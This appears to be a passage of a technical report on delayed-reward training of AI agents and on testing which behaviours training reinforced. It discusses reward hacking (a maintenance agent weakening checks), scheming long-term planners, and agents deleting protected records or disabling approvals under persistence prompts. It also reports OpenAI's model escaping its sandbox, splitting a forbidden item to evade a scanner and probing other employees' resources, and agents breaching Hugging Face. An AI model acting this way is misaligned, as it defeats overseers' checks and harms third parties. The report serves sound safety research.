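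Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Another learner then benefits from its investment, so cooperating no longer helps the first learner survive. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

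The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the audience faster towards a single type of user. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it doesn't measure how much real services change them. But it shows that a remedy can pass a simple test and fail in a richer setting. The more direct precaution for the maintenance agent is to choose between versions using approval or an independent check that the agent can't influence.

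### Whether long training produces long-term goals

Another reason to avoid training on distant outcomes is that the agent may acquire long-term goals of its own. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. It also argues that testing is unlikely to uncover this in a sufficiently capable agent. A summary with the same title (2024) from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, explains that it is hard to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it an opportunity to do so.

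They conclude that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (their abbreviation for such agents) and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal applies only to sufficiently capable agents, so it wouldn't cover every agent trained on a long task. *Position* (2025) also raises concerns about catastrophic risk but argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

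An agent could plan over a long task without caring about anything after the task ends. In a 2023 report on whether AI systems might scheme, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term *beyond-episode goals* for goals that concern what happens after the period whose outcomes training rewards. A model might acquire one because nothing in training teaches it to stop caring when that period ends. It might then behave well during training so it can pursue that goal later, and reward alone couldn't distinguish it from a model with no such plan, because both would earn the same amount.

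Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper, considers this plausible but doesn't expect it by default. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that developers could easily train a system to be deceptive by accident. But Shah expected reinforcement learning to run over "a week or a month at most", not over a year. A system trained this way should learn to take whatever opportunities would help it score highly by the end of that period. Taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal, and Shah saw no strong reason to expect the system to have one. The host, Wiblin, gives the current limit as a week in the episode summary.

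The disagreement depends largely on how goals generalise. For the maintenance agent, training neither rewards nor penalises anything after turn 200, so any goals it has for later outcomes must come from somewhere else. Shah's argument gives a reason to expect that those goals won't be very ambitious, but Shah acknowledges that the model could still have learned a long-term goal from human writing or extended one from shorter tasks. The experiments with MONA and population-based training can't settle the question because none of them measured such goals.

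The length of an episode is a poor guide to the horizon unless developers also know what persists between episodes and how they choose between models. Krueger's agents had a nominal horizon of one step but still learned to invest in the next, because the selection process covered a longer period than the reward did. Similarly, if the maintenance agent's files or notes carry over between episodes, and developers keep the versions that do best over a month, its effective horizon may be much longer than 200 turns.

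Shah and Cohen and colleagues also disagree about testing. Shah expects many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of oversight, to show up early enough for researchers to work on them, but accepts that a system might behave well until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods would have to hold up across that change. Cohen and colleagues think this problem is serious enough to justify prohibiting the systems in question. Ordinary reward hacking remains a concern even on Shah's view, because agents would still exploit whatever is rewarded during their training period, as with the weakened check.

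### Conditions that favour each choice

Training on distant outcomes works best when the agent can't influence the measurement. If a separate set of tests replaces the maintenance agent's flawed final check, writing tests can still earn +0.10, while weakening a check earns nothing. Training on the outcome may then build patience better than an overseer's feedback would, because the outcome can reflect benefits that people underestimate. The agent must also succeed often enough to learn, and its mistakes during training must be easy to undo.

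Approval is the better choice when the agent can alter the evidence that determines its reward, the overseer can judge individual actions, and an undetected failure would cause serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first, except when training uses a monitor's verdict as a reward. In that case, they advised against passing rewards back over the full episode unless the developers can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning from the monitor.

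Before relying on approval, developers should have overseers rate recorded turns, including early tests, hasty repairs and a few weakened checks. If the overseers rate the hasty repairs above the tests, training will discourage patience. If they approve of the weakened checks, MONA will reinforce a single-step hack.

A limited horizon is a possible compromise. The agent could receive credit for real results over the next 20 turns and for the overseer's approval of its prospects after that. It would learn from experience which repairs work, while the overseer would judge the longer-term value of its tests. Widening a tolerance at turn 60 to help a faulty repair at turn 90 would earn no extra reward, but doing both within 20 turns could again earn one.

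If the agent can alter the outcome and overseers can't judge its actions, neither kind of reward is reliable. The developers should then take away the agent's access to the checks or divide its work into smaller steps. If they can do neither, they should leave the task out of training.

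## Testing which behaviours the training reinforced

After a training run, the maintenance agent passes its final check more often, but the success rate doesn't show which behaviours are responsible. To find out, developers can list the behaviours that training might have reinforced, then compare how often each one occurs before and after training, and how episodes turn out with and without it. They can then try different actions from saved points in episodes and score the results with a measure that training never used. Counting behaviours in recorded episodes takes little work, but only trying different actions from saved points can establish cause, and only for a few behaviours at a time.

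### Listing candidate behaviours

Developers can only test behaviours that somebody has thought of. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates ways of uncovering hidden behaviours in language models, concludes that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. Better tools didn't always help the AI investigators in its experiments, and one tool went unused in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

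The maintenance agent's developers can start with problems already found in other agents. *TraceDance* (2026) drew on about 250,000 sessions from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and catalogued 28 families of potentially undesirable behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. For *AgentSpy* (2026), two assessors reviewed agents' activities and found that agents had read the benchmark's test files in six tasks. The developers should also test for anything that could raise the agent's reward with little effort, such as editing a file that the final check reads.

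AI models can also search transcripts for unexpected patterns. In *Insights Generator* (2026), one model reads a sample of typically 50 to 200 transcripts and proposes hypotheses for further investigation. Its instructions emphasise omissions, because a search can't directly find an action that the agent didn't take. The model has to predict what text the action would have produced, search for that text, and compare transcripts with and without it. Omissions matter for patience because an agent that has stopped writing early tests leaves no message about it.

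Keyword searches can miss important behaviour too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes an agent that scored unexpectedly low in a hacking exercise. The researchers read transcripts and found that it had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", and that some refusals contained no obvious keywords. *Transect* (2026) turns very long transcripts into reports with links to the original records, so that reviewers can check each label. The paper cautions that one such analysis doesn't firmly establish what caused the agent's behaviour.

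### Comparing frequencies before and after training

The developers next run the starting model and the trained agent on the same tasks, with the same tools and time limit, and count each behaviour. Large changes can be detected with few episodes. If the starting model weakens a check in 1% of episodes and the trained agent does so in 10%, detecting the difference takes about 97 episodes of each version, by the usual sample-size formula.

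Errors by the model that labels the transcripts can hide much of such a change. If the model catches 80% of weakened checks but also flags 5% of the episodes without one, a true increase from 1% to 10% would be reported as a rise from about 6% to 12.5%. A tenfold increase would then look like a doubling. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people examined a sample of the transcripts that the automated analysis flagged, which reveals false alarms. Estimating how many cases the analysis misses also requires reading a sample of unflagged transcripts.

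A change in how often the agent does something doesn't show that the behaviour earned reward. A useless habit can become more common by chance or because the model's parameters link it to a useful one. The trained agent may also meet different situations. If it now runs long enough to face twice as many failing checks, it could weaken twice as many without being any more inclined to do so. The developers should therefore also calculate the share of failing checks that it weakens.

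### Training with random rewards

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the model used computer code in its reasoning about 65% of the time before training and over 90% of the time after training on uninformative or misleading rewards. Accuracy rose along with the use of code. Part of the explanation for this rise is that the model already had a useful habit, and training made it more common even though the rewards did not identify right answers.

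Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how training could activate such memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that more accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training harms them less.

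Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that neither account was complete. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They also trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. The gain therefore depended on what the starting model could already almost do.

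A single run with random rewards is a poor control because results varied greatly between runs and between versions of the model. In a separate experiment, the later version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs with random rewards, mainly because four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve versions from that stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8.

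Mao and colleagues also prove that independently drawn rewards carry no information about correctness. Repeating the run with a different answer key but the same random draws would produce the same updates, because the training never uses the key. But if the developers then kept the most accurate of several runs, the key would influence which model they kept.

For the maintenance agent, the developers can shuffle the real rewards among the attempts in each group. In a group with three successes out of eight, three randomly chosen attempts would get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five would get −0.77. Shuffling keeps the advantages the same size but removes their connection to what the agent did.

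Suppose that, over several runs, weakened checks rise to 10% with the real rewards but stay near 1% with shuffled ones. The information in the rewards then probably caused the rise. If summary lines become equally common with both, their spread doesn't depend on that information. The control still doesn't show whether weakening a check earns reward itself or merely accompanies something that does.

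### Comparing outcomes in recorded episodes

The developers can next compare the success rates of episodes with and without each behaviour. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that agents were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed when they fixed an error with a tool or an instruction partway through a run. Fixing the error may have helped, but this association may also arise because errors are easier to fix in easier tasks.

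Such a comparison can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose that at turn 60 repairs are going well in half the episodes and badly in the other half, and that the agent weakens checks mostly when repairs are going badly.

| Repairs at turn 60 | Share of episodes with a weakened check | Chance of passing without it | Chance of passing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well | 2% | 50% | 65% |
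| Going badly | 18% | 10% | 25% |

Weakening a check raises the chance of passing by 15 percentage points, whether the episode was going well or badly. But nine out of ten weakened checks occur in episodes that were going badly, so episodes with a weakened check pass 29% of the time, compared with 32% for the rest. A developer who relied on this comparison would conclude that the shortcut slightly lowers the agent's chance of passing, and would expect training to eliminate it.

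Comparing only episodes in the same situation would fix this example. Zhang sets out two conditions for such comparisons to reveal an action's effect. First, among episodes in the same situation, the agent's choice must be unrelated to how the episode would have turned out under either action. Second, both actions must occur in that situation. The developers can check the second condition by counting how often each action occurs, but they can't check the first directly because it involves outcomes that nobody observed.

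### Restoring the state and trying an alternative

In a *restored-state comparison*, the developers return to a saved point, run some copies with the original action and some with an alternative, and let the agent finish each one. Because the developers choose the action, the agent's reasons for preferring one can't distort the result. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar when they changed only the nationality in a loan application.

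Zhang writes the effect as

$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^{a} - R^{a'} \mid z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\right]$$

Here *z* is the restored state, *R*<sup>a</sup> is the final reward after the original action *a*, and *R*<sup>a′</sup> is the final reward after an alternative *a′* drawn from a stated set of options *q*. The symbol ρ covers everything about the rest of the episode, including the policy that finishes it, the time limit and the grader. Zhang first shows that the average difference in final reward between the copies is an unbiased estimate of this effect if the developers restore the same state, both actions are possible there, and both sets of copies use the same ρ. Giving both copies the same random numbers can make the estimate less noisy but doesn't change what it measures.

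The alternative an action is compared with can change the sign of the result. If the agent would otherwise have continued as usual, weakening the check at turn 60 raises the expected reward by 0.15. If the alternative is a careful repair that would have passed 50% of the time, the same action lowers it by 0.05. The result also depends on which policy finishes the episodes, because a trained agent may be better than the starting model at exploiting a weakened check. The developers should state the alternative and the policy before they run the test.

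### Why text logs may not be enough

Zhang's second result shows what can go wrong without restoration. Suppose a cache of temporary files is out of date in half of the episodes, and the maintenance agent clears it in exactly those episodes. A tool's output shows the agent whether the cache is out of date, but the log keeps only the first few lines of the output, which don't include that information. Every episode passes.

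The log would be the same in two different worlds. In World A, an out-of-date cache breaks the software, and clearing a current cache does no harm. In World B, an out-of-date cache is harmless, but clearing a current one deletes files the software needs.

| Cache | What the agent did | Recorded result | Result of the other action in World A | Result of the other action in World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
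| Out of date | Cleared it | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Current | Left it alone | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In World A, clearing the cache changes a fail to a pass in half of the episodes and makes no difference in the rest, so its average effect is +0.5. In World B, it makes no difference in half and changes a pass to a fail in the rest, so its average effect is −0.5. No number of extra logs would distinguish the two worlds, because both produce the same text, actions and rewards. Restoring one episode of each kind and forcing the other action would show which world is the real one.

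Real logs are seldom this uninformative, and conclusions drawn from text can still be correct. But developers who rely on logs need some reason to believe that nothing important is missing. They can reduce the risk by recording the complete tool output, the state of the files and anything the harness removed from the agent's history.

### What has to be restored

For a software agent, the saved state includes the files, databases, running programs, the harness's memory and the text in the model's context. Giving the model the same text again restores only the context. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, showed that this doesn't exactly reproduce even the model's computations. Computers round the results of additions, and the order in which they add numbers depends on how the software groups requests, so the same text can lead to slightly different probabilities.

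Matteson measured the consequences on school-level arithmetic problems. At points where a model was undecided between two tokens, Matteson tried both and compared four continuations of each. Among cases with a measurable effect, repeating the measurement changed whether the estimate was positive, negative or zero in 15.1% when the model restarted from its saved internal state, and in 33.8% when the text was fed in again. Most changes were between zero and a small effect, and changes between positive and negative were uncommon. Every difference disappeared when the software performed the additions in a fixed order.

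The errors showed no consistent direction, so they should largely cancel out when averaged over many continuations. They matter more when researchers use only a few continuations to select the most important tokens. When one selection used re-fed text and the other used the saved state, 68% of the tokens in either selection appeared in both, compared with 84% for two selections from the saved state. Developers can measure this noise by running the same comparison twice before interpreting any difference.

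### What the comparison costs

To test the step at turn 60, the developers can run 353 continuations with the weakened check and 353 without it, which is enough to detect a ten-point effect. Each continuation lasts 140 turns, so the test takes about 98,800 turns, the equivalent of 494 full episodes. At 500,000 tokens per episode, that is roughly 250 million tokens. Detecting a 15-point effect would take only 160 continuations of each kind, the equivalent of 224 episodes.

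Checking all 200 turns this way would take about 70,600 episodes, or 35 billion tokens, since an average of about 100 turns remain after each one. Running only four continuations for each action would reduce this to about 800 episodes, but the results would be nearly useless. Even if no action had any effect, about 48 of the 200 turns would show a difference of 50 points or more by chance.

Running all 706 continuations from one saved point measures the effect only in that situation. The developers usually want the average effect across the situations in which the agent weakens checks, so it is better to run one pair from each of 353 episodes. This takes about the same computation if the step falls near turn 60. Fewer pairs may be enough, because both copies in a pair face the same difficulties. For example, about 212 pairs would be enough if the underlying chance of passing varies between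 saved points with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

The agent weakens a check in 10% of episodes, so the developers need about 3,500 recorded episodes to find 353 examples. A training run produces more than that, but the records are useful only if the harness saved the state or can rebuild it by rerunning the agent's commands. Zhang notes that resetting a software environment can take seconds to minutes, which adds to the time every continuation takes.

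### Choosing which steps to test

The best behaviours to test are those that became more common with the real rewards than with shuffled ones. Developers should also test steps that changed something the final check reads, which they can find by listing file edits, and steps where a critic's prediction rose sharply. Steps that would be hard to undo, such as deleting data, are worth testing even if they are rare.

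Some training methods select steps by how uncertain the agent was. One that Zhang describes, CARL, matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates by concentrating on uncertain decisions. But Zhang stresses that uncertainty doesn't measure an action's effect. Selecting steps this way would miss a weakened check that had become routine. Also testing a few randomly chosen steps would give developers some idea of what their selection rule misses.

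Testing many behaviours also produces false positives. To limit them when testing 20 behaviours, the developers can divide the usual 5% significance threshold by 20, but detecting a ten-point effect then takes about 670 continuations per action instead of 353. Screening all the behaviours on one set of episodes and retesting only the promising candidates on another may take fewer continuations.

### Scoring with a measure that training never used

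A restored-state comparison measures an action's effect on whatever score the developers choose. If they use the flawed final check, the comparison will accurately show that weakening a check adds 15 points to that score. They also need a score that the agent's actions can't corrupt, such as one based on separate copies of the original checks. They can calculate both scores from the same continuations, so the second takes little extra computation.

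The table gives illustrative results for the maintenance agent. Differences are in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Frequency before and after training | Difference between recorded episodes with and without it | Restored-state effect on the final check | Restored-state effect on separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes proper tests | 20% to 35% | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| Weakens a check | 1% to 10% | −3 | +15 | 0 |
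| Adds a summary line | 40% to 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded episodes make tests look twice as valuable as they are, perhaps because the agent writes them mostly for easy tasks. Weakening a check is an unintended strategy because it raises the training score without improving the software, but in the recorded episodes it looks harmful to the score. Its real effect is clear only when the last two columns are read together.

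The zero in the last column has a margin of error of about seven points in either direction, based on 353 continuations of each kind, so a weakened check could still make the software noticeably worse. The separate tests could also share a mistake with the final check if the same person wrote both from the same faulty specification. If the developers use the separate tests to choose between versions of the agent, they can no longer treat those tests as independent and will need another measure for the next round.

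### How well published methods meet these standards

Zhang audited the reporting in 42 papers on credit assignment for language models. Nearly all included the basic comparisons, but far fewer showed that the comparisons were fair or that the results were repeatable.

| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives the whole episode one score | 40 |
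| A test of what the credit method itself adds | 39 |
| The same model, data and computing budget for both methods | 19 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents and groups of agents. This shortage of repeated runs is a serious weakness, because the random-reward experiments show that identical training set-ups can produce widely different results.

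The 42 audited papers are not a random sample, even of the survey's 56 main methods, so the counts don't describe the whole research area. Two researchers agreed on 88.5% of their labels for which difficulties each method addresses, but that figure doesn't apply to the counts in the table. A paper that omits repeated runs may still describe a good method. None of the fields described in the audit covers whether a paper's researchers looked for unintended strategies, so they could have missed one even if the paper has a perfect record.

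### Tracing a behaviour back to training episodes

A restored-state comparison shows how an action affects the score, but not which training episodes led the agent to take that action. Developers may want to identify those episodes before they remove data or change a task, and *data attribution* is meant to find them. It is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training because each episode changes the policy, which then produces different episodes.

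*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for PPO that explains a version of the model using only the most recent batch of experience. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea across several rounds by estimating how training would have gone without a particular piece of data. This is closer to what developers of patient agents need, because a habit may build up over hundreds of updates.

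*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first had brief supervised training to connect the invented word "QZXBT" with another invented word. Early in the training that followed, it received a bonus for some answers containing "QZXBT". Standard attribution methods then compared the update from each training step with the change that would produce the behaviour. They identified the responsible steps more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the steps by the size of their updates, without looking at the behaviour, matched or beat the best of these methods in two of three runs.

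Results for individual answers were even less stable. The conclusion about one method changed between training runs, and in one case it changed when Nautiyal sampled new answers from the same model. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial behaviour, but its results are a good reason not to trust an attribution score from a single run.

Retraining without the suspected data gave a clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The maintenance agent's developers could retrain without the episodes that contain a weakened check, and compare the result with a run that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen episodes. This requires at least two more training runs, preferably with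 several seeds each, so it makes sense only for behaviours serious enough to justify the extra training.

### Tasks that nobody can rerun

Restoring the state is impossible when the rest of the task takes place in the outside world. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the examples of building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can repeat the events thousands of times with small changes to find out which action worked. Patel argues that current training methods need both a clear measure of success and tasks that many copies of an agent can attempt in parallel.

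If an agent runs a shop for a year, spends heavily on staff training in the first month and makes a profit, the profit doesn't show that the staff training helped. Running 706 continuations, as in the maintenance example, would take 706 shop-years, and even then the customers, competitors and economy would differ between shops. The agent might also have made its profit by misleading customers, and complaints might not appear until after the year ends.

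Developers can build a simulator, as Patel suggests for websites and office software, which are laborious but possible to copy. A simulated shop would show how an action affects simulated customers, so developers would have to check its predictions against real shops before relying on them, particularly for the behaviour they are testing.

They can also assign actions at random in advance. If the agent ran 40 shops, they could choose 20 at random to receive the early staff training. This prevents the agent from choosing the training for shops that were already likely to succeed, but with only 20 shops in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the chance of making a profit from 30% to about 70%. Random assignment works better for small decisions that recur often and show results within days, such as how to answer a complaint.

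The developers may still be able to run a full comparison on parts of a long task. They can restore the shop's accounting software and test whether the agent hides a loss, even though they can't restore the shop's customers. For the year as a whole, they may have no reliable way to find out which actions produced the profit. If they then reward all the actions for a good year, they would reinforce any deception along with the useful preparation.

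## Recognising unintended persistence in a trained agent

Developers train agents to keep trying because agents often stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents continue until they have verifiably finished a stated amount of work, and found that even stronger agents had difficulty with large amounts. But persistence can also become an unintended strategy. The maintenance agent might keep editing software that already works, or look for a way around a check that it can't pass honestly. Developers need to test the trained agent directly for both habits.

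### Continuing past the point of usefulness

Repetition is the easiest sign to count. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, software agents in long conversations increasingly reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries. A program can count these in the logs, but it should skip repeats that follow a change, since rerunning a test after a repair is good practice.

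Developers can also find when the maintenance agent stopped improving the software by copying the software every 20 turns and running the separate tests on each copy. If 36% of copies pass at turn 140 but only 30% pass at turn 200, the last 60 turns made the software worse overall.

Evaluators should score the software as it stands, because a score for the best version so far can never fall. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, used a best-so-far score for agents working on ten hard optimisation problems. When an agent tried to stop, the harness could tell it to keep going, up to six times. The average quality of the best solution rose from 0.650 without reminders to 0.780, with no further gain after the fourth reminder. The score couldn't show whether the last two reminders led agents to spoil good solutions.

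### From giving up too early to persisting too long

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* that the length of training examples can affect persistence. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,400 completed runs by a stronger model working in a computer terminal. They varied only how much of each run the model learned from, cutting it off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of the stronger model's responses.

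Each trained model made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The task rows show successes out of eight, with the average number of turns per attempt in brackets.

| Result | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Repair an old Fortran build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
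| Recover an archive password | 0 | 0 | 4 (27.1) | 5 (32.6) |
| Fix a web scraper | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Use the Vim text editor | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

Dang and colleagues describe a shift from stopping too early at 4,000 tokens to productive persistence at 12,000 and excessive persistence at 16,000. The Fortran task supports the benefit of longer examples because the build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so every success required a recovery. The clearest evidence of excessive persistence is in the 16,000-token model's failed attempts at the web scraper task. The model often had a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then either corrected it repeatedly or introduced an error that broke the script. Across all tasks, successful runs also grew from an average of 10.8 turns at 12,000 tokens to 12.7 at 16,000.

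The results on individual tasks fit this account less well. Success on the web scraper fell from eight to three between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but the runs didn't get longer, so extra persistence can't explain the drop. On the Vim task, the model with the shortest examples had the longest runs. The fall from five successes to three between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens is also within the margin that Dang and colleagues attribute to chance.

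The team then trained at 8,000 tokens first and continued with selected longer examples. The best version had 126 successful attempts, compared with 110 for ordinary training at 16,000 tokens. Continuing with all the eligible long examples gave 123, so the selection added little. Most of the gain came from the two-stage schedule, which also involved extra training.

This agent was trained by imitation, with no reward, discount factor or critic. Its behaviour shows that an agent can learn to persist too long from examples alone, but not how delayed rewards affect persistence.

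### Treating a restriction as an obstacle

An agent that meets a restriction can stop and report it, ask for permission or try to get around it. To find out which it does, developers need tasks that it can't finish within the rules. Lee and colleagues built three. In the first, the agent had to reduce a store of records to a size limit, but the records under a legal hold exceeded that limit by themselves. In the second, it had to release software that lacked the required approval. In the third, it had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data a privacy policy protected. In all three, the agent could stop, report the problem and leave everything intact.

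The researchers compared agents with and without a persistence prompt, which told them not to leave the task unfinished and reminded them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Across four models, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 29.2% without the prompt to 58.3% with it.

| Task | Three open-weights models, without and with the prompt | Commercial model, without and with the prompt |
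|---|---|---|
| Reduce the record store | 18.8% and 56.2% | 0% and 68.8% |
| Release the software | 66.7% and 97.9% | 0% and 0% |
| Send the customer list | 31.2% and 52.1% | 0% and 12.5% |

The commercial model's figures rest on only 16 episodes each, but they show the danger of relying on one test. A developer who tested the model only on the software release would have found no violations, yet with the same prompt it deleted protected records or tampered with the limit in most of its attempts at the first task.

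Some agents switched off the approval requirement or rewrote the check that enforced it, much as the maintenance agent weakens a check. Others raised the size limit or replaced deleted records with invented entries.

How much supervision helped depended on what the user did. With the persistence prompt on and no user present, the three open-weights models broke a rule in 68.8% of episodes. The rate fell to 41.7% when a simulated user asked them to justify each completed step, and to between 47% and 49% when the user stayed silent or agreed. When the user expressed trust and told them to carry on, the rate was 65.3%, which was indistinguishable from the rate with no user. In the supervised episodes, the agent also paused for approval before its first change, so the user's replies may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test on three models, including the commercial one, telling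 agents to write down the basis for each decision reduced the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% with no user present. One model kept the notes in every episode but didn't improve, so written reasons don't prove that an agent is respecting the rules.

Lee and colleagues produced persistence with a prompt, and they don't claim that persistence from training works the same way. Developers can adapt the study's test by giving the starting model and the trained agent the same impossible tasks with identical prompts. Detecting a difference as large as 29.2% versus 58.3% would take about 42 episodes from each model. Each impossible task also needs a matching solvable task, because an agent that gave up on everything would never break a rule.

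### A model trained for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model trained to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI, earlier models would stop and return to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

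In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then used that weakness to publish the result. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

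OpenAI tested the model before giving staff limited access to it, but writes that its existing pre-deployment evaluations, which it doesn't name, missed these failures. It says that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss what a long-running model does, and that a test should match the length of real use. For example, a 50-turn test of the maintenance agent would end before the weakened check at turn 60.

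### Forgetting early instructions

An agent may also break a rule because it has lost track of it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models became less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grew longer, but kept following instructions to do something. One possible reason is that an agent told to add a phrase to every answer can copy its recent answers, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no examples to copy. According to the paper, this is only part of the explanation, because a prohibition near the start must also compete with all the text that follows.

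The harness can worsen the problem when it summarises a long history to save space, because the summary may leave out the rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven families of models and found that agents that had reliably refused a forbidden action performed it after such a summary. Exempting the rules from summarisation, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to 0%, although the paper also reports conditions in which simple versions of this remedy fail.

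Developers can distinguish forgetting from disregard by giving the maintenance agent a rule at turn 1, such as "do not edit the checks", and a tempting opportunity to break it at turn 20, 100 or 180. In half of the episodes, they repeat the rule just before the opportunity. If violations are more common at later turns but disappear when the agent has just read the rule, forgetting is the likely cause. If the agent breaks a rule it read one turn earlier, a better memory won't help. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 20% between two of these turns takes about 73 episodes at each.

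### Sequences whose steps each look acceptable

The maintenance agent could weaken a check over several turns, none of which looks wrong on its own. At turn 60 it moves the tolerances into a settings file, at turn 75 it adds an option for a looser value, and at turn 90 it turns the option on. A reviewer who approves one turn at a time might accept all three as ordinary maintenance.

OpenAI's model did something comparable when it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, the model split the forbidden item into parts that the scanner didn't recognise and reassembled them later. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so anyone reading the whole record could easily have seen its purpose.

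Developers can look for unintended persistence by judging a whole sequence of turns by its result. They can compare everything that the final check depends on at the start and end of an episode, and ask a reviewer to explain each difference. They can also show single turns to one group of reviewers and whole sequences to another, including some with a known circumvention. If only the second group catches it, approving single turns is inadequate protection. This also matters for the MONA method, because its safety depends on overseers who judge one action at a time.

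### What OpenAI changed and what remained

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Because its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs, it trained the new one specifically to remember them. OpenAI reports that the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts", but gives no figures and no comparison that separates the effect of this training from that of the other changes.

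To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with its safety prompts turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it explored computing resources without good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

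These remaining cases show that the model still sometimes went beyond what its task required. The model also might not attempt the same action again in a replay, so a replay without circumvention doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

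METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%.

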